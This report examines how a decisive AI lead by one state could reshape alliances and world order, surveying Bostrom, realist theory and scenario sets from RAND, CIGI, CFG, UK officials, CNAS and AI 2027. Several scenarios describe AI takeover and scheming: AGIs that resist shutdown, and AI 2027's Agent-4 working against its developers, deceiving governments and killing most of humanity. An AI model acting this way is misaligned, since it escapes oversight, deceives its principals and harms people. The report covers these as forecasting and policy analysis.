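# How a decisive AI lead by one state could change the international order

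## What a decisive AI lead means

A decisive AI lead is an advantage in artificial intelligence so large that the state holding it could impose its will on all the others. No state has one. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes the AI world as bipolar, with the United States and China dominant. It lists India, Japan, South Korea, the Gulf states and the European Union among the middle powers, which have real influence but cannot compete with those two at the frontier of AI. This report examines what would happen to alliances, international rules and the independence of everyone else if one state or bloc (the leader) pulled far enough ahead of the one trying to catch up (the follower). Any answer relies on claims about a technology that does not fully exist yet and on much older arguments about how states treat a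 stronger state.

### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. Writers set these thresholds differently. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) measure AGI against the most competent humans and note that a few people think AGI already exists.

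An ordinary technological lead rests on people, money and machines, all of which a rival can also acquire. Those who take the prospect of a decisive AI lead seriously think AI could be different because it could lead to an intelligence explosion, a period of rapidly accelerating progress in which AI systems help engineers build better AI systems, which then help even more with the next generation. Rendall and colleagues point out that this feedback loop could include chip design and manufacturing capacity as well as software, and they see its early stages in the current use of AI coding agents in AI engineering.

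In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2014) expresses this idea as an equation. The speed at which a system improves equals the research effort going into it (optimization power) divided by the difficulty of improving it further (recalcitrance). If the AI does all the work and the difficulty stays constant, capability grows exponentially. Bostrom then considers a faster case, in which the difficulty falls in inverse proportion to the system's capability *I*, and outsiders supply a constant effort *c*. While the AI contributes nothing, the growth rate is *cI*, and Bostrom picks *c* so that capability doubles every 18 months. Once the AI's own contribution matches that of the outsiders, the rate becomes (*c* + *I*)*I*. The next doubling then takes seven and a half months, and capability grows a thousandfold in under 18 months. Bostrom offers these calculations only as illustrations,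 and physical limits would end this growth at some point. The result depends on how fast the research problems get harder, which he concedes nobody understands well.

### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

Bostrom also supplied the standard term for a decisive lead. A project has a "decisive strategic advantage" when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from any attack that others could mount, now or later. The United States and Russia, for example, can destroy each other but cannot control each other.

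A fairly small lead could become decisive if progress accelerates. In one of Bostrom's examples, a project needs twelve months to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. After nine months, the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and progress is faster in the last three. The leader starts six months before the follower. It reaches strong superintelligence at month twelve, and the follower's progress does not accelerate until month fifteen. The leader could use those three months to disable the competing project.

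The example assumes that the follower does not obtain the leader's methods in the meantime. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its developers to others through trade, copying, publication or theft, normally reduces the leader's advantage. Bostrom doubts that it must do so indefinitely. A follower that has fallen too far behind may be unable to use what it copies, and a sufficiently strong leader might stop leaks or sabotage its rivals.

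A decisive lead could end in what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom sees benefits, chiefly an end to arms races and to other problems that many independent powers cannot solve together. He also warns that a bad singleton might last forever. When one state ruins itself, others can overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for its reformers, but a singleton would have no such neighbours.

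A decisive strategic advantage could exist without a singleton, because a state with the advantage could decline to use it. States could also, in principle, create a singleton by treaty when none of them is far ahead.

### Being ahead, being able to dominate, choosing to dominate

Much of the argument about AI and world power moves from one of these to the next, though each step needs its own support. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), which sorts published expert statements into three camps, sets out the steps under the name "dominance doctrine". In this doctrine, a state automates AI research and gains a lead that nobody can close. It turns the lead into new weapons, defences and factories, then uses these to stop every other AI programme, by threat or by force.

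A state may not hold the AI lead attributed to it, because the most capable systems belong to companies. By Segal's figures, the US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The Pentagon has already fallen out with one of these companies, Anthropic, over the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. If a government cannot direct its companies, their lead does not give it an advantage that would worry a rival. Bostrom expected governments to gain this control by nationalising any project that looked close to a breakthrough.

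Opinion divides most sharply over capacity. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, asserts in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage. The experts whom Amadori and colleagues place in the "replacement" camp expect AI to take over much human work without producing any military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others. Rendall and colleagues collect more specific doubts. One is that brilliant ideas still have to pass through procurement and production. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and others expect spies to make any advantage short-lived. A state could also gain what the research organisation RAND calls a decisive economic advantage, a lead that economic feedback widens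 until the follower cannot restore the balance. Whether its advantage is military or economic, the leader must also keep control of its own AI. The "extinction" camp denies that it could, in which case no state would end up in charge.

A state with the capacity to dominate others might choose not to use it. The nearest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, when, Bostrom suggests, the United States may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to get one. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, among others, favoured launching or threatening a first strike to preserve the monopoly. The United States instead proposed the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put an international agency in charge of nuclear technology. Stalin, who could see that his side would be outvoted, rejected it. Bostrom gives several reasons for such restraint. Governments rarely risk what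 they have for a chance at much more, they observe moral limits, and they cannot foresee how an unprecedented seizure of power would turn out. The conspirators would also have to fear one another, and conquest by nuclear war would have caused almost unthinkable harm.

That last reason is the most likely to stop applying. Bostrom argues that a state would be far more tempted to disarm all the others if it could do so without killing anyone. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten about a widely read AI scenario, also argues that the holder of superintelligence might manage a bloodless change of regime, and so would have a strong incentive to act before its rival caught up. American restraint in the 1940s is therefore weak evidence about how a leader would act if it could dominate without bloodshed. It does show that a government with a fearsome advantage can decline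 to strike even when respected people urge it to.

### How other states respond to a stronger one

Bostrom's reasons for restraint all concern the leader, while scholars of international relations have focused more on the other states. Their starting point is anarchy, which in this field means the absence of a common authority to make and enforce rules, and does not imply chaos. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* explains that realists, the school that puts power and self-interest first, conclude from anarchy that each state must ensure its own survival.

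Under anarchy, the policies that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. Scholars call this the security dilemma, which Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later reassessment of his article, describes how states with compatible goals can still end up in competition and even at war. AI may make the dilemma worse. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI from a satellite as they can planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about which of them is ahead.

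*Grand Strategy* (McCallion, 2024) defines the balance of power as both the distribution of capabilities among states and the equilibrium that may form between them. Balancing means building up one's own strength, or allying with others, against the strongest state. Bandwagoning means siding with it. Scholars have long disagreed about which is more common, and *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) calls the answer critical to grand strategy.

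In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz argued firmly that states balance against a dominant power. He thought a world with one great power was the least durable arrangement, because dominant powers exhaust themselves by taking on too much abroad and because weaker states fear unbalanced power even when its owner behaves well. Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler all provoked others to resist their drives for dominance. Robert Gilpin, another realist, instead saw history as a succession of orders made by hegemons, according to Ikenberry's summary in *Power, Order, and Change in World Politics*. In a hegemonic order, one state is strong enough to set the main rules for the rest. Such an order mixes coercion with consent, and it can last for decades or centuries before wealth and technology spread and a rising state overturns it, sometimes by war. In *The Problem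 of Order*, the opening chapter of *After Victory*, Ikenberry adds that leading states have used postwar institutions both to lock others into a favourable settlement and to restrain their own power somewhat, which eased fears of domination.

Balancing may be as strong a tendency as Waltz believed and still come too late. Waltz predicted that a balance would return but admitted that he could not say when. In 2000, he named China among the candidates to restore it. A quarter of a century later, Segal describes AI as a two-power field, but the followers in Bostrom's worked example have only three months.

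### What realignment would consist of

An AI lead could change the international order to very different degrees. The smallest change would be in alliances, as states that are behind ally against the leader or its rivals' allies switch to its side. The leader might go further and change the rules, such as those on who may build advanced AI. Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, proposes that a victorious United States offer China and other adversaries non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for a non-proliferation regime.

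Lost independence is harder to see from outside, since a state can keep its flag and borders while others make its important decisions. As examples, Waltz cites the Dominican Republic, where the United States toppled a government by sending 23,000 troops within a week, and Chile, where it undermined Salvador Allende without openly using force. Covert regime change is a secret operation by one state to replace another state's government. Dependence can have a similar effect less visibly. Segal notes that technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or AI models in a dispute over taxes or regulation.

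The deepest change would be one state ruling the rest. Waltz distinguished changes within the international system from changes of the system itself. He put even nuclear weapons in the first group, because states still lived in anarchy after 1945, with no government above them. A state that fully used a decisive advantage would replace that anarchy with hierarchy. By Waltz's own reasoning, the past would then no longer be a guide to the future, and his expectation that states will meet power with power would no longer hold, because it depends on anarchy.

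### Scenarios, forecasts and model results

Claims about such changes can be scenarios, forecasts or model results, which readers easily confuse. A scenario, such as Bostrom's race with the six-month head start, is a coherent account of a possible future that planners use to test their assumptions, without claiming that the events will happen. A forecast gives the probability of an outcome, usually by a certain date, so it can be judged against what happens. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 AI experts gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047, and many people now expect AGI within a decade. A model result, such as the thousandfold growth in Bostrom's calculation, is what follows from a set of equations and starting values. It cannot be used to estimate how likely such growth is until someone measures the recalcitrance.

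The evidence on a decisive AI lead takes all three forms, but none of it is a direct test, because no state has held such a lead. Some analysts combine a few key uncertainties into a grid of possible futures, or narrate one future event by event. Historical comparison can establish how long earlier technological leads lasted, though none of those technologies could carry out research to improve itself. Economic simulations of one country outgrowing the rest depend on their assumptions about automation. Military analysts assess hypothetical weapons against existing nuclear forces. Game theorists work out when a state that is behind would prefer a preventive war, one it starts now because it expects to be weaker later, but they have to choose the payoffs themselves. Surveys collect opinions from people who have never seen a decisive AI lead. In tabletop exercises, people play governments or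 companies and respond to unfolding events, so the decisions are made by real people, but the players don't face the consequences.

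## Scenario sets built by crossing key uncertainties

When planners cannot say which future is most likely, they can use the matrix method to describe several that differ in important ways. They pick a few major uncertainties, combine the possible values of each in a grid, and write a scenario for some of the cells. Governments and think tanks have used this method repeatedly since 2023 to think about AI, and a few of their scenarios include one state far ahead of all the others.

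### How planners build a matrix

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how British officials built a set of scenarios for use across the UK government. They started by asking how AI might develop by 2030. Then they looked for critical uncertainties, meaning factors that are very important and very hard to predict. Important but predictable factors belong in every scenario, and planners can ignore those that hardly matter. The first version of the exercise, in 2023, had five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics.

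The team gave each uncertainty two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each produce 32 combinations, too many to write up. The team compared every outcome with every other and threw out combinations containing outcomes that could not plausibly occur together. Thirteen remained, and experts voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative.

For the 2026 update, the officials treated job losses as a sixth uncertainty and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six. Those scales allow 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, but the office published five scenarios, chosen mainly by expert judgement. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that officials can add a policy to each one and test how it would fare.

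### A worked example

Suppose a planner wants to know whether one state could dominate the others in 2035, and picks three uncertainties: how fast AI progresses, how easily others can copy it, and whether frontier developers are in one state or several. If each uncertainty has two possible values, crossing them gives eight scenarios.

| Progress | Copying | Frontier developers | Situation in 2035 |
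|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Hard | In one state | The lead grows and nobody can follow: lasting dominance is possible |
| Fast | Hard | In several states | A race that one state might win by a few months |
| Fast | Easy | In one state | A short period of dominance until others catch up |
| Fast | Easy | In several states | Very powerful AI in many hands, nobody dominant |
| Slow | Hard | In one state | A comfortable lead, but others have years to respond |
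| Slow | Hard | In several states | A long contest between innovators |
| Slow | Easy | In one state | An ordinary technological lead that wears away |
| Slow | Easy | In several states | Competition over price and adoption |

Only the top row contains a state that could expect to stay dominant. In the second, a state could reach that position if a small head start grew into a large gap, as in Bostrom's example of a six-month lead. In the third, the leader would have to act quickly or lose its chance.

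The planner would next look for inconsistent combinations. If copying is easy, a single state is unlikely to stay alone at the frontier for long, so a strict planner might delete both rows that combine easy copying with a single leader. But that would also remove the short period of dominance, when the leader might do something irreversible.

Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the US government, apply a very similar grid in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or run into limits, whether catching up will be easy or hard, and whether China is racing for the frontier or concentrating on using and copying existing AI. If superintelligence is achievable, catching up is hard and China is not racing, the United States stands alone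 at the top. If catching up is easy, that position is brief. It might not last even if catching up is hard, because Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing as soon as the United States succeeds. The world can therefore move from one cell to another, and a government can help push it, for example by tightening export controls on chips to make catching up harder.

Chip controls also show how planners test a policy. In the world where superintelligence is achievable, copying is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten the controls as far as they could be enforced. If AI has limits, copying is easy and China is racing, they think controls would do less good and might even hurt American efforts to spread American systems abroad. Two officials who disagree about chip controls may therefore agree about strategy but differ on how easy AI is to copy. Sullivan and Feldman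 advise governments to choose the world they think most likely, test each proposal against it, and then ask how much damage the policy would do in the other seven and whether they could reverse it.

### RAND's eight AGI futures

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight futures in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, written for RAND. They assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world. They read the literature, drafted a set of scenarios, discussed the draft in 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers, and then revised it. They chose futures based on the size of their consequences rather than their likelihood.

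The first dimension is centralization, meaning whether one actor leads AGI development or several race closely. The second is the geopolitical outcome, which has four possible values.

| | United States gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several developers** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
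| **One leading developer** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", companies in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI. The United States and its allies adopt it faster and jointly deny their adversaries advanced chips, so the gap between the two sides widens. The coalition's lead depends on allied cooperation because the United States does not control the chip supply chain alone. It also depends on technical leadership bringing geopolitical advantage, and Pavel and colleagues admit that a quick imitator might do just as well.

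In "Cold War 2", no country has a decisive lead. AGI is so expensive that only the United States and China can afford it, and they build roughly equal versions despite trying to stop each other. This counts as a gain for China because the United States loses its clear economic and military edge. Both countries deploy autonomous aircraft, ships and submarines amid tension over Taiwan, and both try to tie other countries to their own AGI. They have little opportunity to cooperate on safety.

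In the "Wild Frontier" scenario, AGI is cheap, chips are widely available, and powerful models spread through open release or theft. Companies, criminals and political radicals gain abilities that only states used to have, and governments exhaust themselves responding to them all.

"The Corked Bottle" begins with an accident, such as an AI malfunction that damages critical infrastructure. Frightened governments agree to restrict AGI and let international monitors into their data centres. The United States and China both sign the treaty but evade it, so development only slows. Verification is patchy, and each country watches the other for suspicious scientific breakthroughs or bursts of economic growth.

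"The New '90s" is the single-developer scenario closest to a decisive American lead, named after the decade when the United States had no equal. AI turns out to be better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of its development and does not let it spread. Foreign competitors are more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in applying it. Faster research brings economic growth and military strength, and Washington decides which other countries get access. This scenario requires the United States to depend little on others for what it needs, keep its systems secure, control its AGI and preserve its legitimacy at home.

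In "Authoritarian Advantage", China becomes dominant mainly because it uses AGI more widely and its system of government copes better with the disruption. Surveillance becomes almost perfect, robots replace low-skilled workers, and AGI gives the leadership honest advice that subordinates are afraid to give. China gains influence in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East by offering surveillance technology, infrastructure and shared computing power. The United States, meanwhile, suffers from unemployment, disinformation and unrest. This domestic trouble weakens its alliances as much as China's strength does, because the United States turns to protectionism, which strains relations with allies whose economies are tied to China's.

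In "The AGI Coup", a coalition of AGIs, rather than any state, becomes the dominant geopolitical actor. A few companies rush to release superhuman systems without adequate safeguards, and armed forces come to rely on them. The systems coordinate with one another, pursue their own goals and become too essential for anyone to switch off. Pavel and colleagues do not try to explain how the takeover would happen, and they call part of their reasoning highly speculative.

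"Mushroom Cloud Computing" is the scenario in which a lead causes a war. China fears that American AI and chip restrictions will leave it permanently weaker, so it takes drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips. Pavel and colleagues compare this reasoning with Japan's before Pearl Harbor, but note that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and deep ties to the world economy.

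Two of the eight futures thus have a dominant state, but that proportion is not meaningful. The second dimension of this grid is an outcome, whereas Sullivan and Feldman's three questions are all about causes. Pavel and colleagues chose the four outcomes in advance and looked for assumptions that would produce each one twice, once with a single leading developer and once with several. Every outcome appears in both rows by design, so the grid cannot show that centralization leads to dominance. Their conclusion that centralization is perhaps the most crucial factor comes from their interviews.

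The columns also reflect an American point of view. Pavel and colleagues considered a fifth outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain power over the rest of the world, but merged it into the first two columns. That outcome could matter most to a middle power.

### Canadian, European and British sets

In March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office brought about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives together in Ottawa. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe the grid they used. It had five possible speeds of AI progress, two levels of human control over AI, and three arrangements of frontier developers (many, two, or one with an unassailable lead). Multiplying these gives 30 combinations, of which the organisers kept five:

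- **AI Stall**: progress almost stops, but existing AI spreads widely.
- **Precarious Precipice**: AI is powerful and mostly controllable, and could jump to AGI at any time.
- **Hypercompetition**: two or more actors control superintelligences.
- **Hyperpower**: a single actor controls the only superintelligence.
- **Rogue ASI**: nobody can control the artificial superintelligence (ASI) that someone has built.

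In narrowing their set of scenarios, Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme cases because governments neglect them. They skipped AGI and went straight to superintelligence because they think AGI would quickly lead to it. Although they consider human control of superintelligence highly unlikely, they kept that scenario because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

"Hyperpower" is close to Bostrom's singleton. The leader uses its AI to build better AI and to undermine its competitors. Whoever controls the superintelligence has, by assumption, "effective omnipotence" over everyone who lacks one. Cass-Beggs and da Mota worry most about which faction would control it. A small group in a company or government could seize the system, rule permanently and impose its values on later generations. They suggest that even citizens of established democracies might be safer if several military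 powers controlled the superintelligence jointly, since each could threaten to retaliate against a partner that tried to take it over.

In "The New '90s", Pavel and colleagues imagine one leader in control of the most advanced AI and a government that manages the social disruption and shares out the benefits. Cass-Beggs and da Mota see a serious risk of global tyranny in roughly the same position. Neither grid can show which outcome would follow, because neither has an axis for the institutions that would hold the leader in check. "Hypercompetition" could also end in more than one way. If two states had superintelligence, neither could be sure of defeating the other without serious harm to itself, so they might settle into a stable balance or blunder into war.

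The workshop organisers sort policies into "no regrets" actions, which are useful in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", which might prevent disaster in one of them. They would start on both kinds now, because AI might advance too suddenly for governments to wait. But some of the bets conflict. For a stall, the organisers propose removing rules that slow the adoption of AI, while for "Precarious Precipice" they propose international limits on adoption, if needed. A government cannot pursue both fully, so it has to judge which future is more likely.

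The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, adds to the method by giving each scenario two endings. CFG's *The future of AI* has five scenarios and two main variables, which are whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control advanced development. In "Plateau", AI companies run short of good data, and by 2027 defence analysts no longer expect AI to bring a decisive military advantage. The leading company then gambles on a training run with five times the computing power of any earlier public model.

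In one ending, the gamble fails, investors flee and people get used to modest but useful AI. In the other, it succeeds, but a rival matches the breakthrough four months later and releases its model openly. Hackers remove the safeguards, and the resulting cyberattacks push the United States, the European Union and China to pass matching laws against publishing the largest models. No state gains control over the others through the breakthrough because the methods leak so fast. In a second CFG scenario, "Big AI", a few companies take over the market, and in one ending even governments cannot challenge them. A grid that lists only states would leave out these companies, though they are the dominant actor there.

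Two of the British scenarios suggest that alliances could shift a long way without a decisive lead. In "Open Frontier", AI progress slows and freely available models nearly catch up with the best. China becomes the main supplier outside the United States and Europe, and gains influence over the countries that depend on its systems. The world largely divides into an American and a Chinese sphere, although neither country is far ahead technically. In "Transformation Economy", two American companies hold almost the entire market. Britain and many other advanced economies depend on foreign AI for productivity and defence, although no one has threatened them.

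### CNAS's phases and the conversion of AI into power

A grid usually presents futures as alternatives, but a real rivalry might pass through several of them. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, Jacob Stokes arranges US–China competition in four phases:

1. Both states are pursuing AGI.
2. One state is about to achieve it.
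3. One state has it and the other does not.
4. Both have it.

A decisive lead would have to come from the third phase, and the length of that phase would matter a great deal. If AGI arrives gradually, or if outsiders cannot detect it, the phases may not be clearly separate, and a government might not know which one it is in.

Stokes lists five mechanisms by which AGI could change the balance of power. It could speed up economic growth and production, give a state more influence over the information people receive worldwide, or provide new military capabilities. It could also escape human control on a large scale, and all these changes could have political consequences. The mechanisms can work against the state that builds AGI. A leading state might gain new weapons while mass unemployment divides its society, much as happens to the United States in RAND's "Authoritarian Advantage" scenario.

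His central claim is that AGI would not automatically give a state geopolitical dominance. The state would have to apply it to particular tasks that bring wealth, power or influence, and the AGI would have to do those tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. He argues that this could sometimes prove unworkable because of cost, as well as the familiar hurdles of procurement and production. For example, an excellent missile designed by AGI adds little to a country's strength if an older, cheaper one would hit the same targets.

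People who believe in an intelligence explosion reply that a sufficiently capable AI could also design the factories, run the robots and find cheaper methods, so each obstacle to turning an AI lead into power would become another task for the AI. The disagreement is about how much of the work of gaining power is cognitive, and how quickly AI could speed up the rest. Stokes describes his method as informed speculation, and he does not measure the cost of turning an AI lead into power. But by his argument, advocates of a race would need to specify what task the leader would have to complete, what it would cost and how long it would take.

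Stokes also asks whether China is racing. He considers four interpretations of Chinese policy and concludes that the truth is a messy mixture of them. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley. Sullivan and Feldman allow for such intermediate cases, but none of their eight cells is specifically for them.

### Missing probabilities and missing axes

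The Government Office for Science excludes estimates of likelihood from its work altogether. This distinguishes matrices from *AI 2027*, a single detailed story intended to be as accurate a prediction as possible. Matrices also differ from Brandt and Segal's survey in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, which asked experts what they expected across a two-axis map.

The number of cells an outcome occupies does not show how likely it is. In the worked example, lasting dominance occupies one cell of eight, but its probability would be 12.5% if all eight were equally likely, which they need not be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that fast progress has a probability of 30%, hard copying 40%, and a single state at the frontier 20%. If the three are independent, the top row, lasting dominance, has a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 2.4%. But fast progress could make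 copying harder and leave competitors behind. If hard copying has a 60% chance once progress is fast, and a single frontier state has a 50% chance once both of those hold, the probability is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 9%.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments should prepare for AGI or superintelligence even if there were only a 5% chance of either within five years, because so much is at stake. This is a good reason to write plans and set up channels for talks, which cost little, but a weaker reason to take expensive measures, because a government would first want to know whether the chance is 5% or 50%.

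Scenario sets can also include possibilities that planners would discard if they kept only what experts thought probable. An earlier RAND paper, *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), included a "Chinese Surprise" among its four scenarios, although the experts its authors consulted thought a major Chinese advance highly unlikely. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system trained for a fraction of what Western competitors spent, and the Government Office for Science considers that American leadership in AI has been contested since then.

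None of the sets has a main axis for whether superior AI lets a state coerce others that have nuclear weapons, allies and time to prepare, although this question matters most for a decisive lead. Cass-Beggs and da Mota assume that it does by granting the owner of superintelligence near-omnipotence, while Pavel and colleagues build the answer into their choice of outcomes. Adding this as a fourth uncertainty would double the worked example to sixteen cells. It would also split the top row into cases where the leader could dictate terms to everyone else and cases where it would be richer and more advanced than any rival but still unable to coerce a nuclear power.

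## Scenarios told as a chain of events

A narrative scenario gives the order of events that would lead to a particular future, which a grid of futures leaves out. The writer starts from the present, judges what is most likely to happen next, assumes that it happens, and repeats the process from there. The story branches where a decision could send events in very different directions.

The best-known AI scenario of this kind, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander made the prose livelier. They wrote one period at a time, beginning with the one up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

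### The arithmetic of a long story

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Real steps often have a common cause, which changes the result. Say AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each step has a 95% chance if it is fast and a 65% chance if it is slow. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the whole chain now has a chance of about 31%. If 80% is instead the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened, it already accounts for the common cause, and the chance of the whole chain is about 11%.

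Adding detail makes a scenario even less likely to come true. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail, and that some of the details are unlikely. For example, they had to give their fictional AI specific goals, and he puts the chance that they guessed right at perhaps 10% or 20%. He also thinks a story feels more real to readers than an abstract argument. This is a strength, but it also means that detail can make an unlikely scenario more convincing.

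A scenario will also have too few surprises if its writer always chooses the most likely next step. Lifland imagines an extraordinary event that has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who goes month by month will leave it out every time, yet the chance that it happens at least once in five years is 84%. Lifland suspects that *AI 2027* still has this problem, although he knows that critics would have objected to any particular surprise.

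A chain of events with an 11% chance of happening can still be informative if its ending does not depend on every link. Changing one link at a time shows which ones matter. If Chinese spies fail to steal an American model, the American lead grows and much of the scenario still holds. But if AI cannot speed up AI research, no one gains a runaway lead, and the conflict over it does not occur.

### The race in *AI 2027*

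*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al.) follows two fictional companies, the American leader OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent. It measures each company's speed with a multiplier. A company with a multiplier of 10 makes as much progress in algorithms (better training methods, as opposed to more chips) in one month as it ordinarily would in ten.

OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026. By mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power and its best models are about six months behind. Its leaders pool the country's AI research under DeepCent and start concentrating chips at a guarded site beside a nuclear power plant. In January 2027, a new model called Agent-2 raises OpenBrain's multiplier to 3. In February, Chinese agents use an insider's credentials to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in under two hours. The United States retaliates with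 cyberattacks, which do little immediate damage to the guarded site, and both countries reposition forces around Taiwan.

The theft brings DeepCent close to OpenBrain, but China has too few chips to keep up. By August, AI is speeding up algorithmic research 25 times at OpenBrain and 10 times at DeepCent, which is two months behind. At OpenBrain's speed, two months covers about four years of ordinary algorithmic research, so officials start to worry about gaps that would once have seemed trivial. The Pentagon plans strikes on Chinese data centres, hawks in Beijing want action against Taiwan, and Chinese overtures on arms control fail. America's allies know very little. OpenBrain had promised to show Britain's AI safety institute its models before deployment, but it counts only public releases as deployment.

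The story branches in October 2027. Researchers have found signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

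### Two world orders

If the race continues, which the writers consider more likely, Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. China's leader offers unprecedented concessions for a pause, but the American president thinks he is winning and refuses. Each country's AI system then convinces that country's armed forces that the other side is building terrifying weapons. The two governments eventually agree to replace both systems with a jointly designed one, unaware that the old systems have designed it to serve their own goals. In 2030 the new system kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and neither state ever rules the other. Rendall and colleagues also warn that an AI that escaped human control might take the place of the dominant state.

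In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and returns to less capable models whose reasoning people can read. It loses its lead as a result, and DeepCent catches up by December 2027. Meanwhile, the president makes five trailing American companies give up their AGI projects and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. With five times China's computing power, OpenBrain is ahead again by February 2028.

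That July, the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty. The Chinese system, which has no loyalty to China, leaves most of the resources in space to the American side in return for a share for itself. The White House knows the real terms, but Beijing has only a harmless version. Around 2030, after the Chinese government is overthrown with help from AI, countries join a federal world government that has United Nations branding but is obviously under American control. Europe has called for its own AI effort but lacks the ability to mount one, and governments in Africa, South America and the Middle East have watched themselves become irrelevant.

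This is close to Bostrom's singleton, but the scenario leaves open who would ultimately run it. A committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, controls the AI. The committee might hand its power to elected institutions or keep it indefinitely. If it kept it, an American victory over China would leave most Americans with no more say than people in other countries.

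The happier ending also depends on luck, because in these writers' view a state with a two-month lead could win the race without having enough time to make AI safe. Lifland says on AXRP that the team tried to write a version in which making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but could not find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic.

The Chinese AI betrays China in both endings of *AI 2027*. The story therefore never describes two rival governments that each control an obedient superintelligence, the case that would most resemble earlier contests between great powers. Readers cannot use the story to judge whether the American lead would have been enough against a China whose AI stayed loyal.

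### How the early steps have held up

The story gives dates and numbers, so people can check it. When the writers published it, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the figure at roughly 70% to 90% by August.

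| Subject | Prediction in *AI 2027* | The writers' own assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top American company's lead over its domestic rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| China's lag behind the best American models | About 6 months | About 4 months on one index, perhaps more in reality |
| China's share of AI computing power | 12% | Still a reasonable estimate |
| Chinese state pools the country's AI research | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
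| Security at leading American companies | Can resist top criminal hackers by mid-2026 | Probably not yet |

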